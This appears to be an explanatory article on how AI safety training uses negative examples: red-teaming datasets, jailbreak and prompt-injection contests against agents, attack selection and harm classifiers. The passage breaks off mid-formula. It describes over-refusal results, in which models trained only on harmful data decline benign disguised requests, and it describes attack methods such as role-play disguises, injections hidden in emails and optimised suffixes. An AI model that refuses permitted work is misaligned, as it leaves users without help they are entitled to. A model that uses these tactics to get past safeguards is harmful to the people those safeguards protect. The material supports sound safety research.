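# Negative examples in AI safety training: jailbreak attempts, bad outputs and hallucinations

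## What negative examples are and how they enter training

A negative example, in the training of AI language models, is a prompt, an output or a piece of text that developers keep because it shows something a model should resist or avoid producing. They train models on thousands of these examples, hoping the models will handle similar cases better. *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?* (Hamdan and Yuret, 2025) traces the practice to Patrick Winston's 1970 machine learning work on near misses. For a language model, a near miss is a wrong answer plausible enough to pass for a right one.

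Developers collect three main kinds of negative examples. One kind is attack prompts, which people or programs write to make a model misbehave. Many of these are jailbreaks, which are meant to get a model to answer a request it was trained to refuse, for instance by disguising a request for a bank customer's PIN as a line in a play. Others are prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker hides in a web page or other material the model reads to override instructions from its user or developer. Much of this material comes from red teaming, the practice of trying to make a model fail in order to find and record its failures. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) released 38,961 attacks that crowdworkers had made on models at Anthropic, the company that develops Claude.

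Collections of anti-patterns hold common but bad ways of doing something, often in code. A typical one builds a database command by pasting in whatever a website visitor typed, so that the database will run any command the visitor slips into the box. Collections of hallucinations hold confident statements that are false, or that the model's source does not support. "Salt water" is a small specimen of the kind of error they contain. It is a wrong answer, which Hamdan and Yuret use as a near miss, to a school-science question about which of four substances is a compound. (Salt water is a mixture; the right answer is table salt.)

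### How training works, briefly

A language model takes in text and gives a probability to every possible next token, a token being a word or part of a word. Training uses text whose continuation is already known. After "The sky is", the model spreads its probability over thousands of candidates. The training program looks up the token that actually came next, "blue", and adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that "blue" gets slightly more probability next time. For a text made of tokens x₁, x₂, …, xₙ, training raises the sum

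log p(x₁) + log p(x₂ | x₁) + … + log p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

where p(a | b) is the probability the model gives to a after reading b. Nothing in that sum depends on whether the text is true or safe.

Pretraining applies this procedure to an enormous body of text, much of it from the internet. The result is a base model, which continues text and does not reliably answer questions. In an example from Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a strong base model given the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was" supplied George W. Bush and then continued with senators, executive orders and calendar trivia. Pretraining has also used most of the computing power. For DeepSeek R1, a well-known reasoning model, Lambert puts everything after pretraining at about 5% of the total, though that share is growing at the leading companies.

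Post-training, the later stages of training, turns the base model into an assistant. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, which keeps the same objective but trains the model on prompts paired with good answers. Developers normally mask the prompt, which means they set the training signal to zero for its tokens. The model still reads the prompt and uses it to predict the answer, but only its predictions of the answer's tokens count towards the training signal. Without the mask, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a model can memorise prompts instead of learning to respond to them.

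Judging which of two answers is better is often easier than writing a perfect one, so preference learning trains models on comparisons. A person or another model compares two answers to the same prompt and marks one as chosen and the other as rejected, forming a preference pair. In the classic method, developers use many such pairs to train a reward model, which gives any answer a single score r. They fit the reward model so that the chosen answer wins with probability σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), where σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains directly on the pairs, widening the gap in probability between chosen and rejected answers (Türkoğlu, 2026, *Large Language Models*).

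Reinforcement learning differs in that the model trains on answers it writes itself. Each answer gets a score, which can come from a reward model that imitates human preferences or from an automatic check, such as whether the answer to a maths problem is correct. Training then makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes this as rewarding a model for desirable outputs and penalizing it for undesirable ones.

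### Four places for a bad example

It would be natural to sort the uses of negative examples by training stage or technique. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) does roughly that, dividing earlier work into prompting, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. (Prompting here means showing the model a bad example alongside the user's question. It leaves the weights alone, so it is not training.) The trouble with this sorting is that "fine-tuning on jailbreaks" could mean training a model to answer jailbreaks well, or training a model to write them. What the model learns depends on the place that the bad text takes in the training record, and there are four:

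1. an input, which the developer pairs with a good answer;
2. an output whose probability training pushes down;
3. text that the model learns to predict, with or without a label that marks it as bad;
4. a sample of the "harmful" class, from which a separate classifier learns to tell harmful from harmless.

Pretraining data includes bad text from the start, as text to predict, but training normally penalizes a model for producing such text only much later, if at all. Two claims in the literature can therefore look contradictory even though both are true. Hamdan and Yuret write that language models are given negative examples only in the final stage of training, by which they mean rejected or low-quality outputs that training steers the model away from. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) observe in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* that pretraining text is full of falsehoods,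 insults, personal data and buggy code, and that models learn to imitate all of it.

### One request, four records

Suppose a bank runs an assistant that can read account records. A user asks it to write a scene from a play in which a clerk reads out a real customer's PIN. The assistant produces a bad output if it writes the scene with the real PIN, and a good one if it withholds the PIN and offers to use an invented number instead. A developer can make four different training records from this incident. The field names in the first three follow Hugging Face's *Dataset formats and types*, the data format guide for a public library of training software.

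| Place of the bad example | Training record | What earns reward |
|---|---|---|
| Input with a good answer | prompt: the play request; completion: the reply that withholds the PIN | Predicting the words of the good reply |
| Output pushed down | prompt: the play request; chosen: the reply that withholds the PIN; rejected: the scene with the real PIN | Making the good reply more probable relative to the bad scene |
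| Text to predict | text: the play request followed by the scene with the real PIN, perhaps with a marker for "bad" in front | Predicting every word, the PIN included |
| Classifier sample | exchange: the play request and the scene with the real PIN; label: 1, for harmful | Predicting the label |

When the attack is in the input, the model only reads it. Refusal training takes this form, pairing harmful requests with refusals. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), drawing on earlier experiments by Bianchi and colleagues, reports that making about 5% of the fine-tuning data refusals is often enough to get safe responses to about 95% of plainly toxic prompts.

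But that record doesn't contain the scene with the PIN. The scene's probability falls only because probabilities sum to one and the good reply now takes a larger share. This effect can be weak. When Hamdan and Yuret fine-tuned a model on correct answers to science questions, the correct answers gained probability, but the plausible wrong ones lost very little.

A model can also learn the wrong lesson from the record and refuse to write plays, when the problem was the PIN. *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026) points out that role-play and hypothetical framings often wrap harmless requests, and declining those is over-refusal. The usual remedy is to add benign look-alikes, which are harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. In this case, the look-alike would be a request for the same play with an invented customer and number, paired with a response that willingly writes the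 scene.

The way the developer stores a record also affects training. Hugging Face's guide includes a few lines of code that join a prompt and its completion into a single text. If the developer trains on that text without putting the mask back, the model is trained to predict the user's request as well as the reply. An attack in the request then becomes part of the text to predict, even though its wording is the same.

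Training can make a bad output less likely only if the output is in the training data or the model produces it during training. Preference pairs include the bad output in the data. In Ganguli and colleagues' study, crowdworkers created such pairs by picking the more harmful of two model replies after each turn. Anthropic trained a preference model on these choices to give harmful replies lower scores, then used those scores in reinforcement learning.

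In reinforcement learning, the stored part of a negative example may be only the prompt. The model being trained writes the response, which makes the example "on-policy", and a low score penalizes that response. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) states the rule in terms of an answer's "advantage", which is roughly how much better it scored than expected. Training makes answers with an advantage above zero more likely and those below zero less likely.

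Of the four places, this is the only one where the model that writes the answers gets a direct signal against the bad scene. But almost everything in the scene is harmless, including the stage directions and the clerk's greeting. The harm lies in four digits, and a single score for the whole answer doesn't identify them.

When a bad scene is used as text to predict, by contrast, training rewards the model for predicting every word of it, so the model learns to imitate the scene unless something prevents it. A developer can filter the text out beforehand, but then the model has no negative example to learn from. Korbak and colleagues also tried keeping the text, with a method called conditional training. They put a "good" or "bad" marker in front of each sentence or line, according to an automatic score. The model learns to predict both sorts of text, each after its own marker, and in use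 the developer begins with the good marker. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) instead changes the training prompt to ask explicitly for the bad behaviour. For the bank's assistant, that would mean adding an instruction to disclose account details. The hypothesis is that a model which learns to misbehave on request will be less likely to do so unasked.

Hamdan and Yuret trained one version of a model to imitate wrong answers and another to imitate right ones. They scored each candidate answer by subtracting the first version's log-likelihood from the second's, so an answer scored lower if it was more likely under the version trained on wrong answers.

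A plain warning does not reliably prevent imitation. In *Learning from Negative Examples*, Enkhbayar (2025) found that a small model fine-tuned on insecure code under the heading "DO NOT USE" still wrote insecure code. Mayne, McKinney and colleagues (2026) report a similar effect in *Negation Neglect* with documents that flag a claim as false.

The danger of imitation mostly goes away with a classifier, because it outputs a verdict rather than a scene. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the setup Anthropic uses, in which each training item is a whole exchange between user and assistant, labeled 1 if it contains harmful content that calls for refusal and 0 if it does not. The drawback is that training the classifier doesn't change the assistant, which would still write the scene with the PIN, and the classifier would have to catch it every time.

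The simplest method is to give each exchange one label. *GLiGuard* (2026) trains on data with three labels per exchange: whether the prompt is safe, whether the response is safe, and whether the model complied or refused. The play request with the good reply counts as an unsafe prompt, a safe response and a refusal, while the same request with the PIN scene counts as an unsafe prompt, an unsafe response and compliance. The training data for *AprielGuard* (2025), another safety classifier, has separate labels for whether an item is unsafe and whether it is adversarial. Of its 327,714 items, 21,076 are adversarial but safe, and the play about an invented customer would probably be one of them.

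## Collecting attacks and choosing which to keep

Before a developer can make a training record about the bank's PIN, somebody has to think of an attack such as the play. Developers get attack prompts from people they pay to attack a model, logs of ordinary users, public competitions and other language models. Each source lacks some attacks that another contains. Because a single contest can now produce more than a million attempts, developers also have to decide which attacks are worth training on.

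### Paid red teamers

For Anthropic's 2022 collection, Ganguli and colleagues hired 324 people in the United States, 307 through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and 17 through the freelancing site Upwork. Mechanical Turk workers earned $7.50 to $9.50 for a set of five conversations, and Upwork workers earned $20 an hour. The researchers told them to make the assistant "behave badly" and mostly let them choose how. Workers wrote a short description of the planned attack before each conversation and rated the result afterwards from 0 ("Not successful") to 4 ("Very successful").

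By their own ratings, workers succeeded about 35% of the time. Three reviewers rated 1,000 of the transcripts again, and agreement between them and the original attacker was only 0.32 on Fleiss's kappa, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. Reducing the scale to "worked" or "didn't work" raised agreement to 0.49. A developer who keeps only the "successful" attacks from this collection is therefore relying heavily on each attacker's own opinion.

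About 50 workers wrote roughly 80% of the collection. Because Mechanical Turk paid by the task, faster workers earned more, and some reused one template that asked for an insult beginning with a given letter, changing only the target and the letter. Nobody tried to get harmful code out of the models, although the models' training data included Python. Anthropic's own staff found that they could make a model abusive by asking it to play a malevolent character, but the released collection lacks that kind of attack. Some workers asked for instructions for making weapons or drugs, but the team didn't know whether those workers had the expertise to judge the answers.

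The attacks are also old. Nearly half of them (17,739) targeted a model whose only safety measure was a set of example conversations Anthropic used to steer it towards being helpful, honest and harmless. The team focused on that model because the team needed the choices workers made while attacking it to train a preference model.

### Logs of real users

Chatbot logs show how people attack models without being hired to do so. *WILDTEAMING at Scale* (2024), from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, describes a way to collect these attacks. The researchers started with two public logs, LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat, and extracted the single-turn conversations that OpenAI's moderation tool flagged as harmful. To remove undisguised requests, they sent each prompt to a model with light safety training and kept only those that produced a harmful answer. About 16,850 prompts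 remained, fewer than 8,000 of them from the million conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M.

The researchers then read about 200 of the prompts and named 35 tactics. They used GPT-4 to separate the underlying request from the tactics in every prompt in the set, and to describe any tactics missing from the list, such as hiding the harm in humour. This produced 105,438 instances of tactics, which the researchers merged into 5,688 clusters with similar definitions.

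The average prompt in this set combined about six tactics. In a sample of 500 prompts from HH-RLHF, the public repository where Ganguli and colleagues released their attacks, the average was under two. Some of that gap probably comes from the filter, which removed the simplest prompts from the logs. But volunteers who want a request answered also seem to work harder to disguise it than people paid per conversation.

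*Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian, 2025) appears to reach the opposite conclusion. In 2.2 million conversations from six public datasets, it found jailbreak attempts hardly more complex than ordinary chat, on measures such as vocabulary, readability and how well the text compresses. But it identified jailbreaks by toxicity. It counted a jailbreak as successful if an automatic scorer rated both the user's and the assistant's text above 0.5, and as failed if only the user's text scored that high. This rule classes a user and a chatbot swearing at each other as a successful jailbreak, and a polite request for a play containing a real customer's PIN as a normal conversation. The finding is therefore weak evidence about disguised requests, which are the ones a developer most wants to find in a log.

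Logs also go out of date. In WildChat, the toxicity of the assistant's replies fell in June 2023 while the toxicity of users' messages held steady, and Creo and colleagues attribute the drop to updates of the underlying models. A prompt that worked before such an update may be a poor guide to what works after it.

### Public competitions

Competitions pay people for attacks that work, not for hours spent or the number of attempts. The organisers choose the target behaviours and record each attack's target model and outcome. Three large recent contests targeted agents, which are models that can use tools such as email or a code editor, and prompt injection was central to all three.

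*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on a month-long challenge in spring 2025 with $171,800 in prizes. Participants attacked 22 models across 44 scenarios. In one scenario, an assistant with access to medical records had to avoid disclosing another patient's file. Injections hidden in third-party material worked in 27.1% of attempts, compared with 5.7% for attacks typed directly into the chat.

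*LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) simulated an email assistant. Participants wrote emails for the assistant to find among a user's other messages. To succeed, an email had to reach the model, get past a defence and make the assistant send a particular message to a particular address. Although participants knew roughly how each defence worked, fewer than 1% of submissions in the first phase managed every step. Emails that evaded a defence were less likely to control the assistant. Only 4% of them triggered the sending tool, whereas about 19% of the emails that a defence caught would have done so. For the second phase, the organisers blocked the earlier attacks and close paraphrases of them, so that participants had to find new ones.

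Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran the contest described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* Its 41 scenarios covered tool use, coding and operating a computer through its screen. An attack generally had to make the agent take a harmful action, such as marking an urgent email as read, without leaving any sign of it in the agent's reply to the user.

| Contest | Participants | Attempts | Successes | Attacks kept |
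|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* | almost 2,000 | about 1.8 million | over 62,000 | 4,700 |
| Abdelnabi and colleagues | 839 | 461,640 | about 29,000 distinct prompts triggered the tool; about 3,000 of them also evaded the defences | all 208,095 distinct prompts, with subsets by difficulty |
| Dziemian and colleagues | 464 | 271,588 | 8,648 | 2,679 |

The email contest has the largest collection and the narrowest goal, since nearly every prompt in it tries to make an assistant send one email. The attacks carry over to other settings to some extent. When Abdelnabi and colleagues replayed them on GPT-4o, 58% worked in the email assistant and 37% in a simple coding agent.

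The other two contests limited how many attacks they kept for each combination of model and target behaviour. The 2025 agent challenge applied a stricter automatic judge and then kept up to five, while Dziemian and colleagues kept up to nine. Without such a limit, one popular template could fill the set. In the later contest, the most widely successful template appeared in 63 nearly identical attacks that worked on nine models and in 21 of the 41 scenarios. There were five such templates, and for four of them a single participant had written every attack.

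A limit per combination doesn't remove every imbalance, because weak models yield more successful attacks. Only 44 of the 2,679 attacks came from successes against Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust model in the contest. Those 44 were unusually strong, succeeding between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models. But none of the attacks collected on Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus 4.5, and the whole set succeeded against it only 2.5% of the time.

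### Attacks written by models

A model can write attacks faster than people can and finish a list of topics that people would leave half done. The second half of the WildTeaming method takes a plain harmful request, draws several tactics at random from those found in the logs, and has a model such as Mixtral or GPT-4 rewrite the request using them. Two small classifiers then discard rewrites that are off topic or no longer harmful.

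The method's benefit is mostly in the variety of attacks it finds. *WILDTEAMING at Scale* compares WildTeaming with PAIR, in which a model keeps revising an attack until it works. Against Vicuna-7B, a small open model, both methods found a working attack for more than 90% of harmful requests. The researchers then tested how often each method could find between one and five *different* working attacks within 30 tries. Averaged over those five targets, WildTeaming succeeded 88% of the time and PAIR 59%. A third method, AutoDAN, scored 19% because it rarely found a second attack that differed from its first.

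But most of WildTeaming's variety comes from the people in the logs. When a model supplies the ideas itself, the results tend to be more alike. *RealityTest* (2026) measured this, though for questions about whether one is talking to an AI, not for attacks. The average distance in meaning between two questions was 0.85 for human-written ones and 0.53 in a set of 100 machine-written ones. The researchers drew thousands of random samples from the human questions, and none was as repetitive as the machine set.

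Machine-written attacks can also be weak against newer models. Abdelnabi and colleagues had GPT-5.4 sort the successful attacks from their second phase into 12 families of technique and write 500 new attacks based on those families. Of these, 90 worked on GPT-5.4-mini and 10 on GPT-5.2. Those rates are closer to a minimum than a maximum, because GPT-5.4 had no opportunity to revise failed attacks. Developers can allow such revision by generating attacks during training, against the current version of the target model.

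### WildJailbreak and its four parts

WildTeaming uses its method to build WildJailbreak, a training set of about 262,000 prompts with answers. The set includes both harmful and harmless requests, and each kind appears in plain and disguised forms.

| | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 50,050 items, like a direct request for a customer's PIN | 50,050 items, like a question about how to change one's own PIN |
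| Disguised | 82,728 items, like the play in which a clerk reads out a real PIN | 78,706 items, like the same play with an invented customer |

GPT-4 wrote the plain prompts. The harmful ones cover 13 categories of risk, and the harmless ones share keywords or sensitive subjects with them. Models then disguised both kinds using tactics from the logs. GPT-3.5 wrote the answers, declining the harmful requests and fulfilling the harmless ones. Each disguised harmful prompt is paired with the refusal GPT-3.5 wrote for its plain version. Models therefore wrote nearly all of the text, though the tactics come from real users.

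To test whether a developer needs all four parts, the researchers trained versions of Llama 2 7B on about 300,000 ordinary instruction examples plus different portions of WildJailbreak. The full version added 50,000 items from each part. The first three columns of the table below show attack success rates, and the last shows the share of harmless requests the model refused. Lower is better in every column.

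| Safety data added | Plain harmful requests | Disguised harmful requests | Human-written jailbreaks from another collection | Disguised harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.1% | 71.0% | 66.0% | 0.8% |
| All four parts | 3.1% | 1.7% | 14.0% | 1.6% |
| Harmful parts only | 5.7% | 0.2% | 36.7% | 54.4% |
| Plain parts only | 1.9% | 57.5% | 43.7% | 1.2% |
| Disguised parts only | 20.8% | 2.5% | 16.0% | 2.8% |

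Leaving out the harmless parts caused severe over-refusal. The model trained on everything declined four of 250 disguised harmless requests, while the model trained only on harmful requests declined 136, apparently because it had learned to treat the disguise itself as a reason to refuse. Refusals of plain harmless requests rose only from 8.8% to 10.0%.

Training on plain requests alone barely protected the model against disguised ones. More surprisingly, a model that had learned to resist elaborate disguises still complied with a fifth of plain harmful requests, so resisting a harder version of an attack evidently doesn't guarantee resistance to the easy version.

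The harmless items may also help with safety itself. Removing them from the full mix raised the success rate of the outside jailbreaks from 14.0% to 36.7%, and removing them from the disguised-only mix raised it from 16.0% to 44.3%. One possible explanation is that a model which sees disguises on both harmful and harmless requests has to look at what the user is asking for, whereas a model which sees only harmful disguises can get by on recognising the style. (The mixes without harmless items may also have suffered simply from being smaller.)

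The 1.7% figure for disguised requests makes the model look more robust than it is, because the researchers produced those test prompts with the same method as the training data. The 14.0% on jailbreaks from another collection better indicates how the model would handle unfamiliar attacks, and is still a large improvement on 66.0%.

The researchers also tried replacing WildJailbreak with existing public safety datasets, including HH-RLHF. With these, 66.0% of plain harmful requests succeeded, which is worse than with no safety data. They suggest this is because most of the data is preference pairs, whose chosen answers may not be good enough to imitate. A developer who reuses a dataset therefore needs to check what its answers were originally meant for.

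Training on just 2,000 items from WildJailbreak improved safety noticeably, but the researchers needed up to 60,000, mixed with 150,000 ordinary examples, to get satisfactory responses more than 95% of the time. WildJailbreak is still used as part of the safety data in Tülu 3, an open post-training recipe that Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) applied to 150 small models in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*.

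### Choosing attacks by how often they succeed

The obvious way to choose among attacks is to keep the ones that work. WildTeaming filtered its logs this way, and so did the organisers of the two contests that kept a limited number of attacks. But an attack that works on one model may not work on the next, which is usually the one the developer wants to protect.

Chang and colleagues tested how well a ranking of attacks holds when the model changes. For each of 25 mixtures of pretraining data, they took three base models that differed only in their pretraining random seed. They put every base model through the same safety training twice, with the examples in a different order each time. Then they tried 3,212 jailbreak prompts on all 150 resulting models, collecting 20 answers per prompt from each. Many prompts used one of 91 attack templates, each applied to several harmful requests.

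The best template on one model was also the best on another in 67% of cases when the two models shared a pretraining run and differed only in safety training, but in only 27% of cases when they came from separate pretraining runs on the same data. The success rates of individual prompts still correlated at 0.81 between separate runs. Each template's score is based on five to 24 prompts, so some changes at the top are noise, but noise can't explain most of the drop from 67% to 27%. A lead of 10 to 20 percentage points between two templates reversed about 25% of the time across pretraining runs, compared with about 2% of the time across repeats of the safety training.

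These models had at most a billion parameters, and nobody has repeated the comparison at the size of a leading commercial model, where each extra pretraining run would be very expensive. If the result holds at that size, a developer who picks the top attacks on the current model and then trains a successor from scratch will have picked partly for quirks that the successor doesn't share.

Testing each attack on several models reduces this risk. In the 2025 agent challenge, as in the later contest, attacks that beat robust models tended to work on weaker ones too, and *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* suggests using this transfer to measure an attack's strength. But strength measures how much trouble an attack causes, while a developer choosing training data wants to know how much a model improves by learning from it.

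### Measuring what an attack adds to a defence

Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *How Jailbreak Attacks Inform Safety Alignment*, score attacks by that second standard. They use a set of attacks S to build a defence, then test the defended model on held-out attacks. The resulting safety score is v(S). Developers can include a penalty for over-refusal in the score.

The value of a single attack then depends on its company. An attack that exposes a new weakness is worth a lot, and the same attack is worth little if the set already contains three like it. The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 for dividing the gains of a group among its members, deals with this by averaging. Put the attacks in a random order and add them to the set one at a time. Note how much the safety score changes when attack i joins. The average of that change over all possible orders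 is the attack's Shapley value:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

In this formula, n is the total number of attacks, |S| is the number of attacks in S, and the sum runs over every set S that doesn't contain i. The first bracket is the share of all orders in which the attacks before i are exactly those in S. The second is what i adds to S. Zhou and colleagues call the score AttackSHAP.

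Suppose a developer has two role-play attacks, A and B, that exploit nearly the same weakness. The safety score is 0 with neither attack, 0.40 with either one alone, and 0.44 with both. A raises the score by 0.40 if added first but only 0.04 if added second, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.22. B's is the same, so the two values sum to 0.44, the pair's total gain. Summing the gains from each attack alone would give 0.80, and summing the losses from removing each attack from the pair would give 0.08.

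Even so, picking the attacks with the highest Shapley values can give a poor set. Suppose a third attack, C, exploits a different weakness and contributes 0.20 whatever else is in the set. Its Shapley value is then 0.20, the lowest of the three. A developer who can keep only two attacks and follows the ranking will choose A and B, which score 0.44, although A and C would score 0.60. Zhou and colleagues therefore also search for good sets of attacks. Their simplest method starts with an empty set and repeatedly adds whichever attack raises the safety score most. In the example, it would choose A or B first and then C.

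Their best-known finding, which doesn't use Shapley values, is that an attack's success rate correlates only weakly with its usefulness for defence. They measured how often each of ten categories of attack succeeded against an undefended Llama-3-8B, and then how useful each was for defence on its own. The Spearman coefficient between the two rankings was 0.215 (1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relation). Role-play never succeeded against the undefended model but ranked second in usefulness. Optimised suffixes, which are strings that a program tunes until the model complies, had the highest success rate, at 62%, but ranked seventh in usefulness.

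The evidence for this striking result is thin. With only ten categories, a coefficient of 0.215 is compatible with anything from a moderate negative relation to a strong positive one. The usefulness scores were also close together (0.890 for role-play and 0.846 for optimised suffixes), so a small change in scores could move a category several places. The most important limitation for anyone assembling training data is that the defence consisted of examples placed in the model's prompt. Zhou and colleagues didn't retrain Llama-3-8B, and attacks that make good prompt examples may not make good training data.

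They did retrain another model, Qwen2.5-7B, on many different sets of attacks, but to test whether Shapley values could be estimated with fewer training runs. Computing exact values for ten categories means scoring all 1,024 possible sets, each with its own training run. After about 200 sets, a small predictive model could estimate the scores of unseen ones fairly well, explaining about 83% of the variation. That makes the method practical for a laboratory that can run a couple of hundred short fine-tuning jobs. The experiment doesn't show whether success and usefulness would still diverge when the defence is training.

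Another experiment, on Ministral-3-8B, compared ways of choosing sets of examples to put in the prompt. The score gave more weight to resisting attacks than to avoiding over-refusal.

| How the set was chosen | Score with two categories | Score with four categories |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0.196 | 0.196 |
| At random (average of five sets) | 0.618 | 0.534 |
| Highest attack success rate | 0.572 | 0.861 |
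| Step-by-step search | 0.854 | 0.940 |

Choosing by success did slightly worse than chance with two categories and far better than chance with four, so success rates have some value as a guide. The search did best both times, but it had an advantage because, unlike choosing by success, it picked its sets using the same safety score that Zhou and colleagues then used to compare the methods.

Kang, Dabas and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model-Native Skills*, tested selection by fine-tuning a model. They gathered 1,494 jailbreak prompts from 32 papers, ran them through Mistral-7B and recorded its activations, the numbers it computes internally while producing an answer. Prompts from supposedly different families of attack often produced similar activations, which suggests that a set can look varied to a reader and still be repetitive for the model. To spread out their selection, they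 started with one prompt and repeatedly added the one whose activations lay farthest from those already chosen.

At every training set size tested, from 50 to 100 attack prompts, a model trained on prompts chosen this way refused more harmful requests than one trained on a random selection, but the margins were small. With 100 prompts, the model refused 498 of roughly 2,000 requests from WildJailbreak's test set, against 461 with random selection. Going from 50 prompts to 100 made a far bigger difference. With random selection, it raised refusals from 125 to 461.

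## Deciding which outputs are harmful, and training classifiers to do it

Every success rate in the previous section depends on a decision about which answers count as harmful. That decision also produces the labels in a training set, so a wrong label affects refusal training, preference pairs and classifiers. People often disagree about these labels, as Ganguli and colleagues' reviewers did. Researchers now usually leave the decision to an automatic evaluator.

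They also tend to leave the definition of harm to somebody else. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, reviewed 76 papers on red teaming, 66 of which reported an attack success rate. Only five of the 76 developed their own definition of harm, and 23 gave none. Another 23 took a definition from earlier work, and 18 relied on whatever the evaluating model treated as harmful. (A few papers did more than one of these.)

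### Eight evaluators and the same answers

To see how much the evaluator matters, Wan and colleagues had different evaluators judge the same 1,040 answers. They got these answers by using optimised suffixes to attack two Meta models, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, with 520 harmful requests from AdvBench, a public test set.

They then applied eight evaluators from the papers they had reviewed. The simplest classed an answer as a successful attack if it contained none of 37 phrases typical of refusals. Three were ready-made classifiers, and four prompted GPT-4o to judge the answer. One of the researchers also labelled every answer by hand and found 48 successes.

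| Evaluator | Success on Llama 2 | Success on Llama 3 | Hand-labelled successes missed (of 48) | Other answers counted as successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand labels | 4.2% | 5.0% | – | – |
| List of refusal phrases | 6.7% | 6.3% | 7 | 27 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 6.7% | 5.8% | 3 | 20 |
| HarmBench classifier | 4.4% | 1.9% | 21 | 6 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 3.5% | 7.7% | 35 | 45 |
| GPT-4o, yes or no, with criteria | 4.4% | 4.6% | 9 | 8 |
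| GPT-4o, yes or no, no criteria | 4.4% | 5.2% | 10 | 12 |
| GPT-4o, scale, with criteria | 6.3% | 6.2% | 7 | 24 |
| GPT-4o, scale, no criteria | 4.6% | 4.6% | 16 | 16 |

All eight evaluators agreed on 928 of the answers, rejecting 918 and accepting 10. They split on the other 112, which included 39 of the 48 hand-labelled successes, the answers that a developer would want to collect.

The choice of evaluator could also change which model looked safer. The hand labels showed little difference between Llama 2 and Llama 3, and six of the eight evaluators put them within one percentage point of each other. But the HarmBench classifier made Llama 2 look more than twice as vulnerable as Llama 3, and OpenAI Moderation made Llama 3 look more than twice as vulnerable as Llama 2. Only the difference under OpenAI Moderation remained statistically significant after Wan and colleagues corrected for multiple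 comparisons.

The same evaluator can give different results depending on which scores the researcher counts as harmful. When GPT-4o rated harm from 1 to 5, counting scores of 3 or more gave a success rate of 4.6%. Counting only scores of 5, as some papers do, gave 1.3%.

### Did the model comply, and could the answer hurt anyone?

Some of the disagreement arises because "success" can mean either that the model did what the request asked or that its answer could cause harm. In an example from Wan and colleagues, a model asked for fake news writes a headline about a pizza-powered Tesla and adds that it is false. A check against the list of refusal phrases classifies this as a success because the model didn't refuse, but a person might well decide that the headline couldn't mislead anybody.

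In the experiment, Llama 3 answered a request for fake news with an absurd story about pirates who demand a victim's underwear. Llama Guard 3 and OpenAI Moderation flagged the story for violence, while the HarmBench classifier and the yes-or-no judge with criteria treated it as parody.

The guidelines for the hand labels weighted the two questions differently depending on the request. For weapons or hacking, an answer with steps towards the goal counted as a success even if the steps wouldn't work. For fake news or insults, the answer had to be capable of causing harm, so obvious jokes didn't count. Another team could reasonably choose different criteria, and Wan and colleagues mainly ask researchers to state which ones they used.

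Suppose the bank's assistant writes the play but has the clerk read out an invented PIN, so it discloses nothing. An evaluator that checks only for refusals would label this a successful attack, and a developer who trusted that label would train the model to avoid a good answer.

Other disagreements were plain mistakes. OpenAI Moderation classified each answer without the request, and it flagged refusals that mentioned bombs. It flagged 34 Llama 3 answers that were not harmful according to the hand labels, and 32 of those contained a refusal phrase. It also has no category for misinformation, which explains 23 of the 35 successes it missed. Of the 58 answers it flagged in total, only 13 were successes according to the hand labels. A developer who trained a model to make those 58 answers less likely would, in large part, be training it not to refuse.

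The exact percentages probably won't carry over to current systems. The two models date from 2023 and 2024, all the requests are in English, and the hand labels come from one person, who could check whether code would work but not whether a claim about an unfamiliar country was true. The attack also rarely succeeded, so the comparison rests on 48 positive cases. But the evaluators also disagreed about a much more effective attack, in which the researchers disabled refusal by altering the models' internal activations. Its measured success rate ranged from 65.8% to 97.1%, depending on the evaluator. Nobody labelled those answers by hand, so it is unclear which evaluator was most accurate.

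### Starting from written rules

A developer can avoid inheriting someone else's definition of harm by writing the rules first and then generating examples to fit them. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic did this for information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The rules, called a "constitution", list in ordinary language which categories are harmful, such as purifying restricted chemicals, and which are harmless, such as explaining high-school chemistry.

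A model with no training to refuse then writes requests in every category, along with harmful and harmless answers to them. Another model removes any refusals, because a refusal labeled "harmful" would teach the classifier to make the same mistake as OpenAI Moderation. Programs then augment the data by translating the examples, paraphrasing them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks. Each example keeps its label because its meaning hasn't changed. The developers also add ordinary harmless text from contractors.

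Anthropic trained two classifiers on this material. The input classifier reads the user's prompt and can block it before the model answers. The output classifier reads the answer as the model writes it, and can stop it partway through. To do that, it has to make a prediction after every token, even though each training example has only one label, y (1 for harmful, 0 for harmless). If pₜ is the probability of harm that the classifier gives after reading the first t tokens, training minimises

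Σₜ [ −y log pₜ − (1 − y) log(1 − pₜ) ]

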